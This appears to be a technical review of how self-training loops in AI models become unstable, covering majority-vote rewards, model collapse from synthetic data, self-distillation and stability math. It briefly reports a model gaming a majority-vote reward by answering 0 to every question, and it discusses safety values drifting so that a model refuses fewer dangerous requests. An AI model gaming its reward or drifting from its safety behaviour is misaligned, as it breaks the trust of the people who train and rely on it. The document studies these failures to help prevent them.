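# Keeping training loops stable when AI models learn from their own outputs

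## How learning from one's own output becomes a feedback loop

In a self-training loop, a model's outputs, or judgements of those outputs, become training signal for the same model or its successor. Developers build these loops because human labels are expensive, and because nobody may be able to write labels for problems near the limit of expert ability. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and put 340 in the class where a model generates data, rewards or a teacher signal that updates its own weights. They also concluded that these loops collapse by default and that engineers have to design against this.

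Suppose a language model answers a maths question ten times, giving 42 six times, 40 three times and 38 once. There is no answer key, so the training program treats the most common answer, 42, as correct and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. On the next ten attempts, the model might give 42 eight times, and the program again makes 42 more likely, whether or not it is the right answer.

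In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model by sampling 64 of its answers to each problem, taking the most common as a provisional label and rewarding the answers that match it. This raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, from 12.9% to 40.2% without any answer key. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train a smaller model on a much larger set of problems. Its accuracy at first kept pace with that of training on the true answers, but then fell while the reward kept rising.

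### Some vocabulary

A model's policy is its probability distribution over possible answers. If the ten attempts above are representative, the policy for that question gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A reward is a number attached to an answer, here 1 for 42 and 0 for anything else. Policy-gradient methods sample answers from the policy, then change the model's parameters to raise or lower the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its "advantage", which is roughly how far its reward is above or below a baseline.

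GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question. *SelectTTRL* (2026) gives the formula as applied to votes, in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each 42 gets an advantage of +0.82 and every other answer gets −1.22. Once all ten answers agree, every advantage is zero, so training no longer pushes the model toward that answer or away from it.

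Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability: H = −Σ p log p. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 using natural logarithms. It would be zero if one answer had all the probability. KL divergence measures how much one distribution, P, differs from another, Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

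Trainers often use KL divergence to keep a model close to a reference model. They maximize the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference. He and colleagues show that under a majority vote, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the winning answer by e^(1/β). If the reference is itself the previous round's policy, the gains compound. With β = 1, the share of 42 goes from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The first of those rounds cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0.61, but the KL divergence is only 0.09, so checking one round at a time reveals little sign of a problem. Real training takes one gradient step per vote and moves only part of the way to the optimum each time, but He and colleagues find that it moves in the same "rich-get-richer" direction.

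### Four kinds of loop

The majority vote is one loop among several, and an error finds its way back by a different route in each.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes the simplest loop, in which developers fit a model to real data, sample a dataset from it, fit the next model to that sample, and repeat. This can do damage even if no one misjudges anything, because a sample can miss rare answers. An answer with probability 0.01 is missing from a random sample of 100 about 37% of the time, and a model fitted to such a sample is unlikely to produce it again. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, reported that models trained this way lose the tails of the distribution, which contain its rare cases. This outcome is usually called model collapse.

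When a model assigns its own reward, its grades feed back into training. The best-known method is majority voting, which rewards the answer the model gives most often. Other methods reward confidence, for instance by rewarding low entropy directly. In both cases, wrong grades cause the harm, and because the same model produces the answers and the grades, it is likely to grade wrongly where its answers are already wrong.

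In self-distillation, the model (the student) learns to match a copy of itself (the teacher) that has extra information in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put an expert's worked example in the teacher's prompt. On a tool-use test, the base model solved 42% of cases without an example and all of them with one, so the teacher has something to teach the student. The student writes a response, and training then moves its probabilities for each token (a word or a piece of one) closer to the teacher's. When the teacher had the student's current weights, small random fluctuations in the token probabilities compounded until training diverged. Using a teacher whose weights lagged behind the student's avoided this.

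Iterated amplification trains a model on the output of a stronger system built from the model itself. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the results. (In the paper's experiments, a hand-written program stood in for the person.) The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. But an error in a subanswer can carry over into the combined answer, and the model can then learn it and repeat it in later subanswers.

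These methods also differ in how much outside input they receive. Self-distillation of this kind draws on an expert's example, and amplification draws on a person's sense of how to divide a problem. The vote receives only the questions, and a generated-data loop receives nothing after the first dataset unless somebody adds fresh material. The amount of outside input probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. Chen and colleagues found that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the check on it is stronger, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's own confidence at the bottom. They describe this as a qualitative pattern and don't claim to have measured a law.

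### The brain's version

Brains face a similar problem. Hebbian plasticity strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, which makes them likelier to fire together again and strengthens the connections further. *Stable Yet Plastic* (McMurray, 2023) explains that if nothing opposed this process, every connection would reach its maximum, leaving no room to store anything new. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare it to the shriek of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. An opposing process, homeostatic plasticity, scales a neuron's synapses up or down until its firing returns toward a target level. Zenke and Gerstner raise a puzzle about its speed, since Hebbian changes can begin within seconds while the best-studied homeostatic changes take hours or days.

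### Three failures that share a name

People use "collapse" for several things that can happen separately, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

A policy loses variety when it concentrates on few answers. If 42 was right, three rounds of the vote at β = 1 raise accuracy on the question from 60% to 97%, and the model nearly stops producing any other answer. That loss of variety seems worth accepting on one question, but it may not be across many. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated rounds of post-training raised single-attempt accuracy but made outputs less diverse and weakened performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

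Now suppose the right answer was 40. The same three rounds lower its probability from 30% to about 2%, so the model becomes less accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can cause this. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote because the sample is small. On a two-answer question where the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a vote of three samples picks the wrong one 35% of the time, and a vote of 64 only about 5%. Taking more samples therefore reduces the second kind of error, but it makes a wrong label more likely when the model's most common answer is wrong.

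Value drift is a gradual change in what a model refuses, prefers or aims at, as a by-product of further training. It can happen without the other two failures. A model could get better at maths, keep a healthy spread of answers, and still refuse fewer dangerous requests than it did a month earlier. Chen and colleagues point to work on self-evolving agents in which safety drifted without an attacker. Value drift is probably also the hardest of the three failures to notice. Developers can measure entropy directly from the policy with almost no extra work and check maths answers against a key, but to detect value drift they have to decide beforehand what to test for, and then keep testing.

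### A correction that arrives late

In all of these failures, a deviation causes its own further growth, and any stabilizer has to reduce the deviation faster than it grows. A two-line model makes this precise, but it is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a training run.

Let x be a small deviation from where the model ought to be, for example the amount by which the log-odds of 42 exceed their proper value. With nothing to oppose it, x grows at a rate g. A regulator pushes back with strength k. It responds, however, to a reading m, which follows x with a delay τ:

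x′ = g x − k m

τ m′ = x − m

The prime marks a rate of change over time. In practice, m could be a running average or a set of test results that engineers collect over many training steps.

To see when deviations die out, try a solution in which x and m both vary as e^(λt). The second equation then gives m = x / (1 + λτ). Putting that into the first and multiplying out leaves a quadratic:

τλ² + (1 − gτ)λ + (k − g) = 0

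Every deviation shrinks to nothing if both roots have negative real parts. For a quadratic, that happens exactly when all three coefficients have the same sign. The delay τ is positive, so the other two must be positive as well:

k > g and τ < 1/g

The first condition requires the correction to be stronger than the growth. The second limits how far the reading can lag, and k does not appear in it. An unopposed deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 in time 1/g. If the reading lags by more than that, increasing k will not settle the loop and will only make it swing faster.

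With g = 0.1 per training step and k = 0.3, the correction is three times as strong as the growth, and the loop is stable only if the delay is under 10 steps. At a delay of τ = 5 steps, the roots are −0.05 ± 0.19i, so x oscillates around zero and the swings shrink about fivefold in each cycle of 32 steps. At τ = 20, the roots are 0.025 ± 0.097i, and the same regulator produces swings that grow about fivefold in each cycle of 65 steps. The overshoot happens because the reading is still high when x returns to zero, so the correction pushes x past zero. With a delay beyond about 99 steps, x grows without oscillating.

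Neuroscientists have studied equations of this kind for years. *Emergent Dynamical Properties of the BCM Learning Rule* (Udeigwe, Munro and Ermentrout, 2017) analyses a standard model of learning in the visual cortex, in which a synapse strengthens only when activity exceeds a threshold that rises and falls with the neuron's average activity. In the paper's simplest case (two perpendicular inputs of equal size, each shown half the time), the equations near equilibrium reduce to the pair above with g = 1 and k = 2, with time measured in units of the synapses' time constant. The equilibrium should therefore become unstable as soon as the threshold adapts more slowly than the synapses. The paper's simulation shows a lasting oscillation when the threshold's time constant is 1.1 times that of the synapses.

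That oscillation stays bounded because no probability can exceed 1, whereas in the linear model the swings grow forever. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) derived that, with two possible answers, a three-sample vote changes the log-odds of an answer with probability p by an average of p(1 − p)(2p − 1) times the learning rate. The slope of this expression corresponds to g. It is one eighth of the learning rate at an even split and falls to zero at p ≈ 0.79. Beyond that point the leading answer still gains, but more and more slowly, until the policy barely changes.

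Large deviations can also keep growing under conditions where small ones settle. Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, found this in a two-variable model of a neural network, and the region in which deviations settled became small as the delay approached its limit. Meeting the two conditions by a narrow margin therefore gives little protection. Using a single x also leaves out the fact that a model's answers to different questions depend on the same parameters. Ding shows that a push common to many questions can add up across them, so that the model ends up giving them all the same answer when it would otherwise have settled on a separate answer for each.

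The model's most optimistic assumption is that m follows x at all. In a majority-vote loop, the only available measurement is agreement among the samples, and when a false answer leads, agreement rises as the error gets worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a false but popular answer that receives the reward and takes a larger share of the vote in each round.

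## Training on generated data: loss of variety and the pull of real data

When each model trains on samples from the previous one, sampling alone reduces variety. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), a short calculation shows how fast variety falls.

### One generation at a time

Suppose the real data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. We draw n = 100 numbers from it and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted mean is the sample's average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from that average. We then draw 100 numbers from the fitted Gaussian, fit another one to them, and repeat.

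The variance shrinks with each generation because a sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true mean. On average, the fitted variance is 1 − 1/n times the true variance. With n = 100, it falls by an average of 1% per generation, leaving 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original variance after 100 generations.

Most runs keep less variance than the average. The changes multiply from one generation to the next, so a few runs that happen to stay wide pull the average up, while the median run keeps only about 13% of its variance. Shumailov and colleagues correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at exactly 1. The median run's variance still falls to about 36% after 100 generations, and they prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Larger samples only slow the decline, as *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of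 Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) also showed.

The fitted mean drifts randomly from one generation to the next. If the curve's variance is held at 1 for simplicity, each fitted mean differs from the previous one by a random error with a variance of 1/n, or 0.01. These errors are equally likely to go in either direction, but nothing corrects them, so after t generations the mean's total drift has a variance of t/100. After 100 generations, the mean is typically about one standard deviation of the original data from where it started.

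Now let a share a of every sample come from the real distribution. The real data pull the average back toward 0:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) μₜ + noise

The noise still has variance 1/n. In the long run, the variance V of the mean has to reproduce itself from one generation to the next, which fixes its value:

V = (1 − a)² V + 1/n, so V = (1/n) / (1 − (1 − a)²)

With 10% fresh data (a = 0.1), V is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053, so the mean is typically off by 0.23 standard deviations, however long the loop runs. Any error halves in about seven generations. With only 1% fresh data, V is about 0.50 and an error takes 69 generations to halve. Fresh data also help preserve variety. At a = 0.1, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value.

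In the earlier two-line model's terms, the mean has a growth rate of zero. Its errors accumulate but don't compound, so any pull toward the truth, however weak, is enough to contain them. No regulator has to measure the error, because real data pull the model back harder the further it has drifted.

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved a general version of this split. The loop ends with a distribution that produces only one value if it receives no outside data. With any positive share of fresh data, the long-run distributions average out to the real one, although each generation is noisier than a sample of real data. Borkar calls this milder outcome "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse.

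### Experiments with and without the original data

The experiment that made model collapse famous used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, roughly as a number of equally likely options. For every 64-token block of the training set, the fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens. The next generation trained on these outputs, which formed a dataset the same size as the original.

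In one version of the experiment, later generations of the model trained on none of the original text, and performance got worse. In another, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. Later generations wrote more passages that the first model would have rated as likely, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about English church towers, the next generation wrote of a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

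Shumailov and colleagues name two sources of error besides sampling: a model family that can't represent the data, and a training procedure that finds an imperfect fit. They also generated the text in their experiment with beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations and so probably removed some variety by itself.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image generators in three training loops. The first trained each generation only on generated images, the second added a fixed set of real images, and the third added new real images in every generation. Only the third loop avoided degradation, according to a summary in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024). Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that without enough fresh real data in each generation, either quality or diversity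 must progressively fall.

These loops mostly drew their generated data from the latest model and discarded older generated data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep all the data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated these stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. In each generation, the researchers used the current model to generate a new dataset of the same size, either replaced the old data with it or added it to them, and trained a newly initialized model on the result. Test error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added.

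Accumulation gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. So the researchers let a purely synthetic dataset grow at the same rate, and performance still declined, though more slowly. They found the same contrast between replacement and accumulation in a model that generates the shapes of molecules. Under replacement, an image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces eventually produced the same face over and over. Accumulation worked much better, but test error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

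Their mathematical explanation uses linear regression. A model learns to predict a label from d inputs, using T examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². Each later generation takes the same inputs, labels them with the latest model's predictions plus new noise, and fits again. The first model's expected squared test error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each new batch replaces the old data, every generation adds that same amount, so the error after n generations is n times as large. If the batches accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so it adds only 1/i² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's.

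The table gives test error as a multiple of the first model's. The last column applies the same algebra to the case where every new batch has real labels.

| Generations | Replace | Growing, synthetic only | Accumulate | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

Under accumulation, the error stays bounded even though the share of real data falls toward zero, so a constant share of real data is sufficient for stability in this setting but not necessary. Stability depends on no single batch of new noise getting much weight. But accumulated data never make the model better than the first one, whereas a thousand generations of real labels would have cut its error a thousandfold.

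### How much real data is enough

Developers who don't keep all their data need some threshold. Bertrand and colleagues derived one for loops that reuse a fixed real dataset and add λ generated examples for every real one. Let ε be the distance between the real distribution and the best model the architecture can represent. Two more constants describe the likelihood near that best model: α for how sharply it peaks, and L for how much its curvature depends on the data. The loop is stable if

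λ (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

and the first model starts close enough to the best one. If the architecture can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition asks for more than two real examples per generated one. At λ = 1/4, an error then shrinks to at most a third of its size in each generation. A poorer architecture needs a larger share of real data.

This condition is sufficient, but it looks stricter than necessary. In the Gaussian example, any share of real data brings the mean back. Bertrand and colleagues also found that a diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise step by step) stayed stable past the threshold on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even with as many generated images as real ones. On a set of faces, the same kind of model was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. Training on generated images alone failed in every case.

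Unlike Alemohammad and colleagues, they don't conclude that *new* real data are needed. In the Gaussian example, a fixed dataset pulls the model toward that dataset's average, which has its own sampling error, while new data pull it toward the true average. This suggests that reusing old data can stop the drift but can't make up for whatever the old data lacked.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, proved a bound that applies to more kinds of model. It requires a property they call recursive stability. Take two real datasets that differ in a single example, run the whole loop on each, and compare the outputs after i generations. A model is recursively stable if the difference stays small, so that no one example can steer everything that comes later. The bound also contains a term for the drift that builds up over generations, which is proportional to

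(1 − (1 − a)^i) / a

where a is the share of real data. With a = 0.1, this factor never exceeds 10. With a = 0.01, it is 63 after 100 generations and levels off at 100. As a approaches zero, it approaches i, so the drift can grow by the same amount in every generation. Theory had earlier asked for much more. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024), which analysed a simple diffusion model, found that a fully synthetic loop needs sample sizes that grow with the fourth power of the number of generations, or else a last generation trained almost entirely on real data.

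### Does this threaten real training?

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse threatens the large models that companies train on web data, partly because they define collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some papers count any rise in test error as collapse, others only a rise without limit, and others a loss of variance or of rare cases. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that keeping the data avoids collapse.

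The language-model experiment has the same ambiguity. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the perplexity in Shumailov's curves rises at first and then settles about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also point out that the expected error in the Gaussian proof grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because variety is lost. This result describes few actual runs, since the mean almost stops moving once the variance is close to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging collapse by what is likely in a single run, because developers of large language models can't average over many runs.

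Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming results come from unrealistic conditions, since existing data remains available after a model is trained, and developers keep adding data and improving their filters. They also calculate how long total collapse would take in a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of D items from the last. The expected number of generations before only one kind of item remains is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution. By this estimate, with roughly a quadrillion tokens of text available, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

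In that same model, though, rare items disappear much sooner, and a larger dataset doesn't protect them, because survival depends on how many times an item appears. A fact that appears once in the average sample has an 84% chance of being gone after ten generations of pure replacement, whether the sample holds a million items or a trillion. For a fact that appears ten times, the chance is 18%. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that real training will lose some rare cases, and say nobody knows how many or how quickly.

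Their critics have two further arguments. One is that variance is the wrong thing to watch. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) agree that variance shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, but found that image quality and diversity fall fast. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, replacing the data each time, and measured how far each generated image was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. The distance fell almost exponentially over the generations, until the models could only copy their training images. Copying began sooner with a smaller starting set, and with 1,024 images the first model was already copying. The entropy of the training set predicted the fall in distance much better than variance did, with a correlation of 0.91 between entropy and the logarithm of the distance.

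The other argument is that generated data can stop a model from improving even if they never make it useless. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) uses the term "strong model collapse" for cases where even a small proportion of synthetic data keeps the error above a certain floor, however much data is added. The paper confirms this effect when training mixes real and synthetic data, but finds that training in two stages avoids it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly defines a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the accumulating loop in the table collapses, although its error never exceeds 1.64.

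The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger case on catastrophic failure, since most of the experiments that show it discard the real data. Their critics are right that avoiding such failure is not enough for developers who add data to improve a model.

### Rare cases and networks of models

Rare cases are also hard to monitor. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. Each generation trained on a mixture of fresh real images and images from the previous model, some of which the researchers had perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical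 bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share.

The perturbation had pushed some pictures of other things across the classifier's boundary, so they counted as bags, and had pushed typical bags toward the edge of their category. Counting the bags alone would not have revealed the problem.

Running many complete loops to find safe settings takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from single generations. They measured how a model responds to training sets with different numbers of rare examples, then calculated how those responses would combine over six rounds. For nine of ten simple test models, the predicted risk of losing the core of the rare category was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round, it was off by 16. Developers could probably use such forecasts to choose the share of real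 data in advance, but the published tests use training sets of only 128 examples.

Models also learn from each other's output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, treat this as a network in which model i takes a fraction wᵢⱼ of its synthetic data from model j. Each model has an amplification factor βᵢ, which measures how strongly retraining magnifies a disturbance in the data it receives. This factor rises with the weight given to synthetic data. The network settles if every eigenvalue of the matrix with entries βᵢwᵢⱼ has an absolute value below 1.

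If two models take all their synthetic data from each other and have factors of 1.5 and 0.5, a disturbance going around the circle is multiplied by 0.75, or about 0.87 per step. It therefore dies out even though one model amplifies it. If the second factor were 0.8, the product would be 1.2 and stability would no longer be guaranteed. One developer's stability can thus depend on how much real data another developer uses.

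Wei and colleagues show that, even in a stable network, training on each other's output smooths away differences between models, including those that come from their separate sources of real data. This complicates the remedy in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which relies on having a variety of models, because they may become more alike.

### Countermeasures

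Including real data in training is the best-supported countermeasure to model collapse, and the early stages of collapse are fairly easy to detect. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list falling entropy, fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare names and topics as warning signs. They also describe collapse as generally irreversible. This is true of a closed loop, which cannot recover a case it has lost, but new real data containing that case can bring it back.

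Some methods filter or correct generated data. Watermarks, hidden statistical marks in a model's output, let developers remove that output from later training sets, but only if the model that produced it added them. Shi and colleagues selected a high-entropy subset from a pool of real and generated images, which slowed the shift toward copying and improved image quality. Developers can also correct generated examples or filter them with a verifier, which brings in outside information without requiring new data.

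Sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, also affects how quickly error grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when each generation's data replaced the previous data, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours probable tokens, than at 1.0, which samples from the model's distribution unchanged. A low temperature removes rare cases from the data before the next generation can learn them. Majority-vote rewards also favour common answers, but they do this by changing the model itself.

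## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches 42 by bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it by good reasoning. Confidence rewards need no vote, because they use the probabilities the model assigned while writing. He et al. compare four such rewards. The first multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, and the second averages their log-probabilities. The third rewards low entropy in the next-token distribution, averaged over positions. The fourth, self-certainty, rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, as measured by KL divergence.

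### What the sharpening theorem proves

He and colleagues prove where repeated voting leads. Let p be the probability of the winning answer and p* the value it would reach after a full optimization against one vote. A real update covers only a fraction s of the distance:

p_new = p + s (p* − p), where p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Once p is close to 1, each update multiplies the probability left for all other answers by

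1 − s (1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1 and full steps, each update shrinks the remainder to 37% of its previous size. With s = 0.1, each update shrinks it to 94%, so it halves about every 11 updates. In the limit, the model produces only responses that end in the winning answer. Those responses keep their initial relative probabilities, so the model could still explain 42 in many different ways.

The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance. It does not assume that the answer is correct, so sharpening the model's preference for it can raise or lower accuracy.

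He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples and rose to 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps, and no winner changed. But their ordinary training runs use only eight samples per vote. When the leading answer has a 10% share, a vote among eight samples will often produce a different winner.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate what this noise does when two answers start close together. Each vote moves the gap between them partly at random, until one is far enough ahead for the reward to widen its lead. If every answer has its own parameter and the steps are small, the runner-up wins with probability

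Φᶜ( gap / (σ√η) )

Here the gap is the initial difference in log-odds, η is the step size, σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By this formula, steps a quarter of the size would cut that to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the answer that led at the start more likely to win, even if it is wrong.

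A network's answers share parameters, so an update to one also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues measured this effect in three language models before training them on multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of which answer would win were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Among 1,792 questions where one answer had reached 95% and training continued, no other answer overtook it. The theorem's first assumption is therefore doubtful in the first steps of training but safe later.

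### Early gains, then a fall

In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, was trained on about 17,000 maths problems and tested on three sets of American competition problems. Its accuracy at first kept pace with that of training on true answers, then fell. While its accuracy was falling, its rewards also became less accurate.

Performance eventually declined under nearly every combination of sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples that the researchers tried, so poor settings don't explain the collapse. Combining the most stable choices only postponed it to around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

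The rewards failed in different ways. The product of token probabilities made responses too short because each added token lowers the score. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.35, whereas a hundred score about 0.00003. Averaging removes this penalty on length but encourages padding. A 50-token solution with probabilities of 0.9 has an average log-probability of −0.105, and adding 150 repetitive tokens at 0.99 improves this to −0.034. Training on either of the two averaged rewards produced repetitive text. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

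To see the effect on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In 22 cases, this answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the highest-scoring sample was usually correct during training, so the reward was strengthening a preference for the correct answer that the tracked answer did not show.

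Training on wrong answers can still help on other problems. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but scores on two of the competition sets had risen. They cite earlier work that attributes the early gains to learning the right output format, which does not require correct labels.

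*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares the combined update from a batch of votes with the update that true answers would have produced. Votes can replace true answers when their errors on different questions have little in common, because such errors largely cancel out. An early rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

Sharpening alone can't explain the later collapse; the damage must also have spread from one problem to another. If the model had just converged on its initial majority answer to each problem, reward accuracy would have settled near the accuracy of the first vote. Instead, reward accuracy fell below 1% in all seven models that He and colleagues tested for this. In another experiment, they took one vote on each of 1,024 problems and kept training toward those fixed labels. Agreement with the labels became perfect, but scores on all three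 competition sets dropped to zero.

### Why more problems make collapse likelier

He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 or fewer and collapsed on sets of 512 or more, even though a model sees each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

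Ding proposes a mechanism. Take N problems with two possible answers each, + and −, and write the log-odds of + on problem i as

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem with strength λ. In a language model, v could represent a tendency to use a particular format or number.

The drift F is the average push that one vote gives to the log-odds. For three samples it is the expression given earlier, with p as the probability of +:

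F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is the difference between the chance that a sampled + is in the majority, 1 − (1 − p)², and the same chance for a sampled −, 1 − p². With learning rate η, average training then follows

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² ⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem separately. It contains 1/N because a problem gets less of the training as the set grows. The second term does not shrink with N, because v collects the pushes from every problem.

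Suppose half the problems favour + and half favour −, all with the same confidence a (the log-odds of the preferred answer). The pushes on v then cancel. If chance shifts all the log-odds slightly toward +, the pushes no longer cancel, and the shift grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a), where F′ is the slope of F. This rate is positive while a is below 1.32, which corresponds to the 79% probability mentioned earlier.

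This sets up a race. Local sharpening raises a, and once a passes 1.32 the shared shift shrinks. With more problems, a rises more slowly and the shift has longer to grow. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives the natural logarithm of the total growth:

Λ = λ² N ln[F* / F(a)]

Here F* is 0.096, the largest value that F reaches. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in when Λ is about 2.6, which means that a chance imbalance has grown roughly 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore

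N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² ln[F* / F(a)])

With a coupling of λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, which gives the preferred answer a probability of 62%, F(a) is 0.0576, the logarithm is 0.514, and N_c is about 506, compared with 536 in the simulations. With an initial confidence of 1.0, or a probability of 73%, F(a) is 0.0909, the logarithm falls to 0.057, and N_c rises to about 4,500. Above an initial confidence of 1.32, the theory predicts no collapse at any size, and in long simulations of such cases, the answer to every problem stayed the same.

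The first result matches the point at which Qwen3-1.7B-Base began to collapse, but this is not confirmation because the match depends on choosing λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.05, the result would be about 2,000 problems. Ding did not measure the coupling in a pretrained language model.

In the simulations, voting with 16 samples instead of 3 raised the threshold from about 550 to 1,560 problems, while a 16-fold increase in batch size only roughly doubled it. Some networks may have built-in protection, because sharpening one answer can also make the model more confident in its existing answers to other problems. This speeds up local sharpening, and if the effect is strong enough, adding problems no longer causes collapse.

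*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that looks like the kind of shared habit Ding describes. A model trained on majority votes simplified a fraction correctly and worked out that the requested sum was 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. A model that answers 0 to every question receives the maximum reward for agreement.

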